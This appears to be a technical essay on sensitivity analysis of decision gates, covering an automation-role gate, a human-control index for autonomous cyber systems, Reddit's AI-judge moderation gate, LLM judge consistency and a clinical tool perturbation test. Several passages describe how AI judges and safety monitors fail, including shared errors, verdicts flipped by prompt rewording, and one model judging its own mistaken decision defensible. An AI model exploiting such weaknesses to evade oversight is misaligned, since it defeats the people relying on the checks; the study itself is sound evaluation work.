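Sobol indices would suit the replay's rejected cases because they can capture joint effects that a one-at-a-time sweep misses. Suppose a case fails two parts, each part depends on its own feature, and each passes in a share p of independent draws. If Y is 1 when the gate approves and 0 when it rejects, each feature has a first-order index of p/(1 + p), and their interaction accounts for the remaining (1 − p)/(1 + p) of the variance in Y. When p is 0.10, each feature alone explains about 9% of the variance and their interaction explains 82%.

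## Moving the thresholds and weights instead of the scores

A different committee might have chosen different thresholds for each gate and different weights for each composite. To test whether those choices matter, we can reverse the earlier tests by holding the scores fixed and varying the rule, as Brown did in the clinical simulation by scaling the thresholds up and down. The simplest result to report is the tolerable shift, the largest change in a threshold or weight that leaves the verdict unchanged.

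### When the two tests are the same

Moving a single threshold gives the same information as moving the score compared with it. The invented three-feature system has a safety margin of 0.05, so it fails if the score drops or the threshold rises by more than that.

The reasons for moving thresholds and weights differ from those for moving scores. A score is an estimate that can be wrong, whereas a threshold expresses how much risk an organisation will accept, so it has no true value. *The General Stability of Ranking* (Chen and Jagadish, 2026) makes the same point about weights, which reflect a judgement about importance and do not come from the data. A sensible range of thresholds to test would therefore come from disagreement among the people entitled to set the threshold.

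Calculating a tolerable shift doesn't require a band. British government appraisers use a similar measure, the switching value, which HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* defines as the value a key variable would have to reach before an option stopped being value for money. In its worked example, a project with an initial cost of £2,000,000 would break even if that cost rose by 29%, to £2,582,000. Equipment costs would have to rise by about 155% to have the same effect, so the initial cost deserves closer scrutiny. The appraiser still has to judge whether a 29% overrun is plausible.

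Moving the threshold is not equivalent to moving the score when the steps are percentages. If a risk score is 0.80 and the ceiling is 0.70, the ceiling must rise by 14.3% to reach the score, but the score must fall by only 12.5% to reach the ceiling. If the analyst reverses the scale so that high numbers are good, the same case scores 0.20 against a floor of 0.30, and the floor must fall by 33% to reach the score, even though the gap is still 0.10.

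When approval depends on several thresholds, varying only one may change no decisions because another is already deciding the cases. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026), tightening one threshold from 85% to 90% across 270 online communities changed nothing for this reason. Moving several thresholds by the same amount is equivalent to adding the same error to every score, so it doesn't test the effect of independent errors.

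Weights are different again. Raising a composite's threshold by 0.05 has the same effect as lowering every feature by 0.05, provided the weights sum to 1. But moving an amount of weight e from feature j to feature i changes the composite by

e × (xᵢ − xⱼ),

so reweighting two features with equal scores does nothing, even if both scores are badly wrong. A weighted average also never falls below its lowest component or rises above its highest. The invented system's lowest feature is 0.72 and its composite threshold is 0.60, so it passes under every possible set of weights. Weights can change a composite verdict only if some scores lie above the threshold and others below it.

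### Four roles in an automation protocol

In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) of Santander AI Lab propose a gate for deciding whether an organisation should automate a job role. Its default settings are for financial services. The gate has four verdicts: automate, augment (AI assists and a person decides), hybrid (AI does the work and a person supervises) and preserve (keep the human role).

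A role goes through five checks in order and stops at the first one it fails. The first check requires automation to bring a net benefit of at least 15%. The other four score risks from 0 to 1, and each score must be below 0.70.

| Check | Risk scored | Verdict if failed |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Losing know-how that staff cannot fully write down | Preserve |
| Resilience | Losing the human fallback when automated systems fail | Preserve |
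| Regulatory exposure | Having to restore human oversight later | Hybrid |
| Social capital | Losing the trust of customers and staff | Augment |

A role that fails the net-benefit check also gets a verdict of preserve. A role that passes all five checks is then scored on a composite of the four risks, with weights of 0.30, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.15 in the table's order. If the composite reaches 0.60, the verdict is hybrid. This last step is meant to catch roles with several moderate risks but no severe one.

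Rodríguez Arias and colleagues apply the gate to four example roles, each with a net benefit of 50%, and calculate how far the deciding ceiling could rise before the verdict changed.

| Role | Verdict | Deciding check | Score | Ceiling | Margin | Tolerable rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice entry | Automate | Composite | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 below | Unlimited |
| Incident triage | Preserve | Resilience | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.12 above | 17.1% |
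| Manager coaching | Augment | Social capital | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.13 above | 18.6% |
| Architecture review | Preserve | Tacit knowledge | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 above | 14.3% |

The last column can be calculated from the two columns before the margin. Three roles each score 0.80 or more on a check with a ceiling of 0.70, so the ceiling has to rise by at least 14.3% before any of them passes. Invoice entry already passes and would still pass with a higher ceiling.

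Lowering a ceiling that a role already exceeds makes the role fail by more, so Rodríguez Arias and colleagues call the three failing roles' downward tolerance unbounded. That holds if only the deciding ceiling moves. Manager coaching scores 0.32 on resilience, which is checked earlier. If the organisation lowered all four ceilings to 0.32, coaching would fail that check and its verdict would change from augment to preserve. Invoice entry would fail the resilience check once the ceilings reached 0.23.

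A tolerable shift also doesn't show what the verdict would be once a threshold moves past it. If the social-capital ceiling rose past 0.83, manager coaching would pass its last check with a composite of only 0.25. Its verdict would go from a person making the decisions straight to full automation, with no supervised stage in between. Architecture review's verdict might not change even after a rise of more than 14.3%, because the gate stopped before scoring its resilience, and it could fail that check too.

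The margins are small compared with the effect of changing a few answers on the form that produces the scores. One yes-or-no field, whether the role detects novel threats, changes the resilience score by about 0.17, more than any of the three failing margins. For architecture review, three small changes together lower the tacit-knowledge score by about 0.12, which takes it under the ceiling: one point less on the five-point scale for expert judgement, an error impact of "high" instead of "critical", and knowledge no longer marked as concentrated in a few people. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge that two analysts could fill in such fields differently, but they have not yet measured how often that happens.

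### Verdicts that rest on a composite

A role that fails a single check never reaches the composite, so the composite's weights cannot affect its verdict. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues therefore describe single-check verdicts as robust to weights and composite verdicts as sensitive to them. They make an exception for invoice entry because its highest risk score is 0.23, and no weighting can raise its composite above that, far below 0.60.

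By the same reasoning, more composite verdicts are unaffected by the choice of weights than they acknowledge. The role they use to illustrate accumulated risk scores 0.65 on all four dimensions, so its composite is 0.65 under any weights and the verdict is always hybrid. Changing the weights can change the composite verdict only for roles with scores on both sides of 0.60. For example, a role that scores 0.68 on tacit knowledge, 0.50 on resilience, 0.66 on regulatory exposure and 0.50 on social capital has a composite of 0.602, so the verdict is hybrid. Moving 0.02 of weight from tacit knowledge to resilience lowers the composite to 0.598 and changes the verdict to automation.

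Single checks also depend on weights, because each risk score is a weighted average of three sub-scores. A British loan-approval role, another of the paper's illustrations, has regulatory sub-scores of 1.00, 0.91 and 0.40. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, it scores 0.85 and fails. Moving 0.25 of weight from the first sub-score to the third lowers the score to 0.695, which passes. That is a large change, but the published sensitivity analysis doesn't test these inner weights.

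### What four chosen roles can show

Across the four roles, no risk score lies between 0.32 and 0.80. Any common ceiling in that gap gives the same four verdicts, so the examples offer no reason to prefer 0.70. They are even less informative about the composite. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues say they calibrated its threshold of 0.60 against these examples, but only invoice entry reaches the composite test, and any threshold above 0.10 would have given it the same verdict.

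The people who set the thresholds also wrote the role profiles, so it is circular for them to cite the robustness of the examples as one of their grounds for the thresholds. The examples show that the gate can separate roles with identical net benefits, which is a fair use of invented cases, and the paper calls the scores illustrative. But the examples can't show how often a real role would land near a ceiling. In another of the paper's illustrations, a loan-approval role scores 0.61 on resilience, which is fairly near the ceiling, and a 13% cut in the ceiling would make it fail. A more useful sweep would count how many verdicts change at each ceiling across all the roles in a bank. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues are comparing the gate with past automation decisions, but have no results yet.

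They reserve the term "decision-fragile" for a verdict that expected changes over time would overturn. The gate projects each risk score one, three and five years ahead at an assumed yearly rate. A role with a regulatory score of 0.62, rising by 0.05 a year, would reach 0.77 in year three, so it gets approval now and a compulsory review then. But at that rate it would cross the 0.70 threshold after about 1.6 years, and the wide gaps between projections would leave the role automated for well over a year after that. The reference software does not yet include these projections.

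### A secure ranking and a fragile pass

Weight sweeps can test a ranking as well as a verdict. An existing measure defines a ranking's stability as the share of acceptable weightings that reproduce it exactly. Chen and Jagadish extend this measure to give partial credit for weightings that produce a similar ranking. In their example, a hiring committee scores candidate A at 97 for aptitude and 95 for experience, and candidate B at 99 and 89. A leads 96.2 to 95 when aptitude has a weight of 0.60, but B leads once that weight passes 0.75.

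Percentages can mislead here too, because they depend on whether the weights are rescaled. *A Framework for Evaluating the Siting of Fusion Power* (2026) uses a formula for the smallest percentage change in one weight that reverses the ranking of two alternatives. For A and B, the formula gives 100%, because it doubles the aptitude weight from 0.60 to 1.20 and leaves the other at 0.40. Rescaled to sum to 1, those weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the same reversal is a 25% rise in the aptitude weight.

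In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026), the ranking and the pass result respond differently to changes in thresholds or weights. The paper scores how much control people keep over autonomous systems run by states, using five weighted dimensions: understanding (0.25), prediction (0.25), override (0.30), time to intervene (0.10) and audit (0.10). Eleven documented incidents score between 0.19 and 0.66, and one hypothetical, well-governed system scores 0.91.

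The threshold is the composite score of a reference system that only just meets the required standard. It has an override score of 0.933 and a score of p on everything else, where p is a probability that depends on the setting. With p at 0.85, the threshold is

0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.933 = 0.875.

Only the hypothetical system passes, by 0.035.

Nayak and colleagues sweep the override weight from 0.15 to 0.45 and rescale the others. The threshold stays between 0.86 and 0.89, and the hypothetical system's score moves with it, so the system's margin never drops below 0.031. At this value of p, the system matches or beats the reference on every dimension, so no set of weights can make it fail, and a weight sweep alone would make the pass look secure.

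Reweighting also cannot move the system from the top of the ranking. Its lowest score on any dimension is 0.85, and no incident scores above 0.70 on any dimension, so it leads under every admissible set of weights. This argument covers only first place, but Nayak and colleagues conclude that the entire ordering of cases is independent of the weights. Raising the override weight from 0.30 to 0.32 reverses the order of two incidents, WhisperGate (0.2325) and NotPetya (0.2295).

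If every incident gains 0.05 on each dimension and the hypothetical system loses 0.05, the system still outranks them all, since 0.80 exceeds 0.75, but its composite falls to 0.86 and it no longer passes. The incidents' failure is much less sensitive to score changes, because their scores would have to rise by about 0.215 for the best of them to reach the threshold.

The pass is weaker still if the scores are combined differently, and OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) recommends varying the method of combination along with the weights. Nayak and colleagues also require each dimension to match the reference, since a high average can hide poor override. The hypothetical system's prediction score of 0.85 exactly equals the reference value, so it has no margin under this requirement.

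Nayak and colleagues also had three separate instances of a language model score the twelve cases without seeing the original scores. All three scored the hypothetical system between 0.80 and 0.82, below the threshold, and scored no incident above 0.37. The system still ranked first but no longer passed. Its new scores were about 0.10 below the original, twice the 0.05 change tested in the perturbation, so that test was too narrow to cover the difference between scorers. Three copies of one model may share biases, and Nayak and colleagues do not treat them as a substitute for human experts. They call the pass the weakest claim in their paper.

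Errors shared by all cases explain much of the difference. If a strict rater takes 0.05 off every score, the ranking stays the same, but any case that was less than 0.05 above the threshold now fails. The ranking can also change while the approvals stay the same. In the hiring example, a pass mark of 90 would admit both A and B at every aptitude weight from 0.50 to 0.80, even though their order reverses within that range. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a framework for evaluating generative AI in companies, uses a weighted index to rank candidates and a separate gate to approve them.

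## Repeated sampling of an AI judge in rule enforcement

When an AI model assigns the scores, an analyst can measure part of their uncertainty by running the model many times on the same input. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the score may differ between runs. This is a Monte Carlo test in which the random draws come from the model, so the analyst doesn't have to assume a range around each score.

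Michael O'Herlihy and Rosa Català of Reddit used this method in *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (April 2026). They tested a model that checks moderation decisions against written rules, and a gate that uses the model's output to choose which communities software may moderate alone. The study covers more than 193,000 decisions on Reddit content, none of which affected the live site.

### What the judge decides

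One model proposes to remove or approve a post. A second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acts as judge. It receives the post, the site-wide and community rules, past rulings and the proposed decision, and it assesses whether the rules support that decision. It writes out its reasoning, cites a rule, and states whether the opposite decision would also be justifiable. Only then does it assign one of three levels:

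- Robustly defensible: a rule directly and unambiguously authorises the decision.
- Plausibly defensible: the rules are ambiguous but could reasonably support it.
- Indefensible: no rule authorises it, the post complies with the cited rule, or the reasoning relies on ideas that are not in the rules.

The more common approach is to count how often a model agrees with human moderators, but moderators often disagree with each other. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.3 million log entries from 24 Reddit communities and found that about one moderation case in seven was disputed. If the rules allow either decision, a model that chooses differently from the moderator is still counted as wrong. O'Herlihy and Català call this the Agreement Trap.

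On a random sample of 26,902 decisions, the moderation model's F1 score, a measure of agreement with moderators, was 45.7%, while the judge found 92.3% of the model's decisions defensible. The gap is inflated because F1 does not count posts that both the model and the moderator approved, whereas the judge's figure does. A better comparison is limited to posts that moderators removed and the model approved, where the judge found 79.8% of the approvals defensible. However, approvals are easy to defend because a post only has to comply with the rules.

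### A gate for whole communities

The gate uses two indices. The defensibility index is the share of a community's decisions that the judge places in the top two levels. The ambiguity index is the share that the judge labels as cases where the opposite decision would also be justifiable. Software may moderate alone only if the defensibility index is at least 0.90, the ambiguity index is at most 0.15, and the community has at least 25 judged decisions. Otherwise, people review the decisions.

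A community with exactly 25 decisions can have at most two indefensible decisions and three ambiguous ones and still pass, so changing a single label can change the result. The choice of posts can also change the result. If 20% of a community's decisions are ambiguous in the long run, a random sample of 25 will still meet the ambiguity threshold about 23% of the time.

### One thousand runs of each case

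For the Monte Carlo test, O'Herlihy and Català ran the judge 1,000 times on each of 100 cases at a temperature of 0.1, a low setting that makes a model's word choices less random. They call a case boundary-unstable if the probability of an indefensible label, estimated from the runs, is between 10% and 90%. Of the 100 cases, 48 were stably defensible, 44 were boundary-unstable and 8 were stably indefensible.

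The cases were deliberately contentious, so the 44% is not an estimate for Reddit as a whole. A preliminary evaluation had marked 50 of them as prone to flipping and 50 as stable. The full test found 31 unstable cases in the first group and 13 in the second, whose instability the preliminary evaluation had missed.

An earlier version of the rule counted a case as unstable if even one run crossed the boundary, so the result depended on the number of runs. A case with a 0.1% chance of crossing on each run would count as unstable in 63% of tests with 1,000 runs, but in only 1% of tests with ten. The 10% to 90% rule avoids this, but a case counts as stable even when the judge rates it indefensible in 9% of runs.

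The gate issues verdicts on communities, not individual cases, although the paper treats an unstable case as one where the gate's decision is unpredictable. Suppose a community has 25 decisions, of which 21 are always judged defensible and four are each judged indefensible in half of all runs, independently of one another. Its defensibility index averages 0.92 and falls below the 0.90 threshold in 31% of reruns. A community with ten times as many decisions of each kind has the same average but falls below the threshold in only 4% of reruns. Unstable labels are therefore most likely to change the verdict for small communities and those close to a threshold.

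A direct test of the gate would redraw every label, recalculate both indices and count the communities whose verdicts change. O'Herlihy and Català do not report such a test, although they ran the judge on the random sample at four temperatures. Those runs suggest that many verdicts could change. The sample's ambiguity index was 18.3% in the main audit, at a temperature of 0.2, but 22.2% at 0.1 and 22.5% at 0.3. They do not explain the difference of about four points, which is large relative to the 15% ceiling.

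### Two definitions of a stable case

The paper also classifies each case by the share of runs that produce its dominant label, the level that the judge assigns most often. A case is "Rock Solid" if that share is at least 95%, "Mostly Stable" from 80% to 95%, "Moderate" from 60% to 80%, and "Highly Unstable" below 60%. At a temperature of 0.1, 27 cases were Rock Solid, 23 Mostly Stable, 27 Moderate and 23 Highly Unstable.

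The two classifications can disagree in either direction, as these invented cases show.

| Case | Robust | Plausible | Indefensible | By the 10% to 90% rule | By dominant label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 runs | 450 runs | 50 runs | Stably defensible | Highly Unstable |
| B | 850 runs | 0 runs | 150 runs | Boundary-unstable | Mostly Stable |
| C | 20 runs | 10 runs | 970 runs | Stably indefensible | Rock Solid |

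In case A, the judge's runs split between two levels that the defensibility index counts equally, so the split barely affects the index. In case B, 15% of runs cross the boundary that the index depends on, even though the case looks steadier. The real data must include cases like A, since 50 cases had a dominant share below 80% and only 44 were boundary-unstable.

O'Herlihy and Català report that no Rock Solid case was boundary-unstable and take this as support for the classification. But the definitions guarantee this result, because if one level accounts for at least 95% of runs, the indefensible share must be either at most 5% or at least 95%.

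They also report that the choice between approval and removal never changed in 100,000 runs, even where the reasoning did. If these are the proposed decisions given to the judge, they could not change, because the design holds them fixed.

### Why a stricter threshold changed nothing

To choose the gate's thresholds, O'Herlihy and Català compared four settings on 270 communities, using a data set of 109,186 decisions.

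| Setting | Minimum defensibility | Maximum ambiguity | Communities that pass | Indefensible share of automated decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.80 | 0.20 | 84.7% | 3.08% |
| Moderate | 0.85 | 0.15 | 77.4% | 2.76% |
| Standard | 0.90 | 0.15 | 77.4% | 2.76% |
| Strict | 0.95 | 0.10 | 62.7% | 2.36% |

Moderate and Standard give identical results because every community that met the ambiguity limit also had a defensibility index of at least 0.90.

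The judge's labels suggest why. In the random sample, it said the opposite decision was also justifiable for roughly 88% of indefensible decisions, 60% of plausible ones and 2% of robust ones. If a community follows these rates and has a defensibility index of 0.88, its indefensible decisions add almost 0.11 to its ambiguity index and its robust ones add about 0.02. It would then stay within 0.15 only if no more than about 4% of its decisions were plausible, whereas the same arithmetic puts the share of plausible decisions in the whole sample near 23%. A community that fails on defensibility will therefore usually fail on ambiguity too.

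The defensibility threshold might well exclude communities at other settings, such as an ambiguity limit of 0.30. The four settings cannot show whether it would, because the other two steps in the table change both thresholds at once. The result also reveals a mismatch with the Monte Carlo test, because the 10% to 90% rule tracks the indefensible label, which feeds the index that was not binding. Variation in the judge's answer about the opposite decision would be more likely to flip a community's verdict, and neither classification measures it.

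For most communities the binding condition is the minimum of 25 decisions. The full data set covers 4,565 communities, and only 270 reach it.

Some of the published results are inconsistent. The paper reports that the Standard gate cuts the indefensible rate from 5.66% to 2.72%, which is a 52% reduction, but it gives the reduction as 64.9%. A pass rate of 77.4% means 209 communities passed, but the paper classifies only 165 as ready for automation.

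### When the judge repeats a mistake

If an AI judge misreads a rule against medical advice as a ban on any mention of medicine, it will call the removal of a harmless post about a hospital robustly defensible, perhaps in all 1,000 runs. The case will appear stable in the test, and another 1,000 runs will contain the same misreading.

O'Herlihy and Català argue that most of the variation they measured comes from ambiguous rules. Scores for the flip-prone cases varied 1.63 times as much as those for the stable cases at a temperature of 0.1, and still 1.52 times as much at 1.0. If random word choice were the main cause, they reason, the ratio would have fallen towards 1. The result shows that some cases are persistently harder for this judge, but clear rules that it applies badly, or posts in languages it handles poorly, would produce the same pattern. As more direct evidence, 121 people rated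 30 cases, and the correlation between their ratings and the judge's levels was 0.66, which is fair agreement on a small set.

The more consistent of two AI judges can be the worse one. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares two small models that scored each response three times. LLaMA-3-8B was exactly consistent 97.3% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 92.3%, but LLaMA's scores matched human ratings less closely. On mathematics, their correlation with the human ratings was only 0.026.

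Adding other judges helps less than their number suggests, because models share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. They estimate that the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, which agrees with the standard formula for n equally correlated votes:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

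If ρ is 1, the formula gives one vote however large n is, so 1,000 runs that all share one misreading count as one vote. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 84 confident errors by a specialised judging model. Three language models repeated the error in 218 of their 252 answers, compared with about 121 expected under independence.

### Other temperatures, wordings and judges

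Even a correct estimate of instability applies only to the configuration that produced it. In the Reddit test, the number of boundary-unstable cases rose from 44 at a temperature of 0.1 to 49 at 0.3, 51 at 0.7 and 57 at 1.0. Answers can vary even at temperature zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges at that setting and found that one changed 0.13% of its answers on a standard benchmark, while another changed 5% to 10%.

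A judge that gives the same answers on every rerun may still change them when the instruction is reworded. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges with pairs of instructions meant to ask the same thing. One judge, Llama 3 8B, gave each of 250 summaries the same coherence rating when the instruction was repeated, but changed a third of its ratings when the instruction was reworded. Most judges changed fewer. On average, rewording reduced agreement by 18 percentage points for coherence, rated on a five-point scale, and by 6 points for yes-or-no questions of fact. No independent reviewer checked that the paired instructions were equivalent, so some of the changes may reflect differences in meaning.

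In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) required three annotators to agree that each rewritten safety policy kept the meaning of the original. They also subtracted the rate at which judgements flipped on identical reruns, because this variation would otherwise look like sensitivity to wording. After this correction, moving a policy's exceptions to the front flipped up to 9.1% of judgements. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable judge tested, showed no excess flips from equivalent rewrites, although 6.3% of its paired reruns disagreed.

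In one example from Weng and colleagues, an AI agent correctly refused a clearly illegal request. The judge rated the agent's behaviour unsafe in every rerun, but rated it safe when the exceptions were moved to the front. Weng and colleagues present this as a failure of stability, although by their description the unanimous verdict was wrong and the new verdict was correct.

The evidence from content moderation is mixed. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), swapping the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" lowered the false-alarm rate of one small model, Gemma-2-9B, from 26% to 4% on an ethics benchmark, but raised its rate of missed violations from 6% to 46%. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports much steadier results under the policy of the social network Bluesky, where 95% to 96% of predictions stayed the same as the instructions became more or less detailed.

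The amount of rule text given to the judge can change the verdict of Reddit's gate. O'Herlihy and Català had the judge assess the same 37,286 decisions from the community r/AskReddit with shorter and longer versions of its rules. With only the rule titles, the ambiguity index was 18.2%, which fails the gate. Adding short descriptions lowered it to 8.8%, which passes. The defensibility index was above 97% both times. The fuller rules are presumably the better basis for a verdict, but rerunning the judge with only the titles, however many times, would not have revealed the difference.

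Changing the judge can affect verdicts more than rewording its prompt. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), one judge gave the same answer under two prompts in 92% of 299 conversations, while its agreement with other judges ranged from 77% to 90%. Ayyagari checked 15 expected results about which of two models gives better answers. Twelve held in all ten reruns of the main judge, but only eight held for every judge that assessed them. O'Herlihy and Català leave a comparison with a second judge to future work. In one of their calibration exercises, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was both the moderation model and the judge, so if it made the same misreading in both roles, it could have judged its own mistaken decision defensible.

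## Changing patient data to test a clinical decision tool

A hospital risk model usually gives the same record the same score every time, so rerunning it, as O'Herlihy and Català reran their AI judge, would show no variation. But two hospitals may file the same condition under different codes or report the same blood test in different units, and a good tool should reach the same decision from either version. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) includes this check in a gate for clinical tools that are not yet in use. It alters patients' data, counts the patients whose decisions flip, and compares the result with a limit.

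Flips can therefore happen at two levels. The tool's decision for a patient can flip, and the gate treats the share of patients whose decisions flip as one more feature of the tool. The gate's own verdict can also flip, for instance when the measured share is close to its limit. The gate's rejection of a tool can be very stable even when many of the tool's patient decisions are unstable.

### Eight criteria

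The tool gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 1 and flags everyone at or above an operating threshold, which was 0.50 in the main experiment. The gate applies eight criteria to the results.

| Criterion | What it measures | Default limit |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Share of patients whose decision flips when their data change, averaged over all the changes | Below 5% |
| R2 | Correlation between patients' risk rankings before and after each change | Above 0.95 |
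| I1 | Gap in AUC between the best and worst demographic groups | At most 0.05 |
| I2 | Calibration error within each group | At most 0.10 |
| S1 | Largest share of patients whose decision flips when the operating threshold moves | At most 10% |
| S2 | Share of patients scoring within 0.05 of the operating threshold | At most 15% |
| D1 | Time taken to score all the test patients | At most 500 milliseconds |
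| D2 | Share of patients whose most influential input is among the top three overall | At least 80% |

A tool must pass all eight to clear the gate. Bellibatlu and colleagues also report whether scores track clinical need, but they leave this out of the verdict because the answer depends heavily on how an analyst measures need.

R1, I1 and S1 each have a 95% confidence interval, calculated by resampling the test patients 1,000 times. The tool passes if the whole interval is within the limit and fails if the whole interval is outside it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. The limits come from published conventions, and nobody has yet checked them against what happens to patients after deployment.

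### Changes that should make no difference

The test is meant to use only changes to the record that leave the patient's clinical state the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues list as examples a diagnosis recorded under a broader code, a laboratory result converted from one unit to another, and a condition entered with a slightly different date. A different decision after such a change would reflect record-keeping rather than medical need. The test doesn't require knowing which decision was right.

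The four changes in the main experiment are cruder. Two add random noise, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.10, to imitate differences between laboratories. The other two multiply the patient's age by 1.05 and 1.06 to imitate a change in units or precision.

Multiplying by 1.05 turns an 80-year-old into an 84-year-old, and a tool may be right to treat the two differently. Real unit changes are also much larger than 5%. A glucose reading in milligrams per decilitre is about 18 times the same reading in millimoles per litre. Adding noise is easier to justify, because two laboratories can get different results from the same blood, but the realistic amount varies from test to test. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe the noise as a baseline and advise hospitals to build a set of changes from their own coding and unit conversions. Without such a set, a flip could be a defect or a reasonable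 response to different information.

### Counting the flips

Write f(xᵢ) for the score of patient i, τ for the operating threshold, and φ for a change to the data. The perturbation flip rate is the share of the n patients whose decision changes:

PFR(φ, τ) = (1/n) × Σ 1[ 1[f(xᵢ) ≥ τ] ≠ 1[f(φ(xᵢ)) ≥ τ] ], summed over i = 1, …, n.

The perturbation sensitivity score, which R1 compares with 5%, is the average flip rate over the whole set of changes, Φ:

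PSS(Φ, τ) = (1/|Φ|) × Σ PFR(φ, τ), summed over every φ in Φ.

Here is an invented example with five patients, two changes and a threshold of 0.50.

| Patient | Original score | After change A | After change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Change A flips the tool's decisions for patients 2 and 4, a rate of 40%. Change B flips only the decision for patient 3, a rate of 20%. The average is 30%, far above the limit. The tool flags three patients both before and after change A, so a hospital that monitored only the number of alerts would not notice the two flips.

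The tool must pass every criterion to be approved, but R1 is itself an average, so good results on some changes can offset a bad result on another. If one change flips the tool's output for 16% of patients and three others flip it for 1% each, the average is 4.75% and the tool passes R1. R2 is stricter in this respect because the ranking must hold up under each change separately.

### Results on seven data sets

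Bellibatlu and colleagues ran the test on 10,000 computer-generated patients and six public health data sets. For each, they trained a model on 80% of the records and tested it on the rest. They used XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. The table gives the results for R1 and S1, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Data | Records tested | Average flip rate (R1) | Result | Largest flip rate from moving the threshold (S1) | Result |
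|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic patients | 2,000 | 6.4% (5.8–7.0) | Fail | 19.9% (18.3–21.7) | Fail |
| UCI Heart Disease, 1989 | 61 | 7.8% (4.1–12.3) | Inconclusive | 34.4% (22.8–45.9) | Fail |
| Diabetes 130 hospital records, 1999–2008 | 19,899 | 0.04% (0.02–0.06) | Pass | 49.1% (48.5–49.8) | Fail |
| NHIS health survey, 2024 | 1,950 | 1.1% (0.8–1.5) | Pass | 22.5% (20.5–24.3) | Fail |
| NHIS health survey, 2023 | 5,423 | 1.7% (1.4–1.9) | Pass | 32.5% (31.2–33.7) | Fail |
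| NHANES examination survey, 2021–2023 | 820 | 2.7% (2.0–3.3) | Pass | 9.8% (7.8–11.6) | Inconclusive |
| BRFSS telephone survey, 2024 | 8,978 | 3.6% (3.3–3.9) | Pass | 64.2% (63.2–65.2) | Fail |

The models also perform better for some demographic groups than for others. They fail I1 on four of the six public data sets, with AUC gaps of 0.183 to 0.328. The results for the other two data sets and the synthetic patients are inconclusive.

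On the synthetic patients, flip rates ranged from 2.5% for one of the age changes to 10.1% for the heavier noise. The average flip rate was 1.9% for a random forest, 2.7% for logistic regression and 6.4% for XGBoost. All three models had AUCs between 0.955 and 0.963, so a hospital comparing them on accuracy alone would have had no reason to expect such different flip rates.

The least accurate model has the lowest flip rate in the table. On the Diabetes 130 data, which concern readmission to hospital, its AUC is only 0.636, yet each change flipped about eight of the 19,899 records on average. Bellibatlu and colleagues take this as evidence that stability is separate from the other qualities, but the reason may simply be that hardly anyone scores near 0.50. Nearly half the decisions flip when the threshold is moved to some other value, most likely because those patients score between 0.10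 and 0.50, too low to be flagged at the 0.50 threshold. A tool that flagged nobody would have a flip rate of zero and pass R1. A hospital might well choose a threshold nearer 0.10 for an uncommon outcome, and the same data changes could then flip many more decisions, but the paper gives no flip rates at lower thresholds.

### Moving the operating threshold

S1 moves the operating threshold through 17 values from 0.10 to 0.90 without changing the patient data. A decision flips if the patient's score lies between the old threshold and the new one. A tool with a threshold of 0.50 therefore passes only if at most 10% of its patients score between 0.10 and 0.50, and at most 10% score between 0.50 and 0.90.

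An accurate tool can fail this test. For example, it fails if 15% of patients have a 30% risk and it correctly scores them at 0.30. The failures in the table may therefore be partly due to many patients having middling risks, rather than to inaccurate scores.

The result also depends on how far the threshold moves. For the synthetic patients, moving the threshold by 0.05 in either direction flips about 2% of decisions, and the flip rate exceeds 10% only at thresholds of 0.25 or lower, or 0.80 or higher. Bellibatlu and colleagues' software also reports the largest flip rate for thresholds between 0.30 and 0.70, which they call the clinically realistic range. That rate is within the limit.

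### Why crowded scores flip

In the five-patient example, change A moves patient 5's score by 0.04 without changing the decision, while change B moves patient 3's score by only 0.02 and flips the decision because that score is closer to the threshold. Kim (2026), in *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets*, measured how much this closeness matters when a company replaces an image classifier with a slimmed-down version but keeps the confidence threshold that decides which images go to a human reviewer. Even when accuracy was nearly unchanged, the replacement altered 7% to 10% of these decisions. The same mathematics applies to a patient scored before and after a data change, because both cases compare two scores with one fixed threshold.

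Choose any distance ε. A decision can flip only if the original score was within ε of the threshold or the score moved by more than ε, so

flip rate ≤ share of scores within ε of the threshold + share of scores that moved by more than ε.

Only 3.6% of the synthetic patients scored within 0.05 of the threshold, but the heavier noise flipped the decision for 10.1%. At least 6.5% of patients, nearly two thirds of those whose decisions flipped, must therefore have started further away and had their scores move by more than 0.05. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe the instability as concentrated in patients near the threshold, which can only be true if "near" extends well beyond 0.05.

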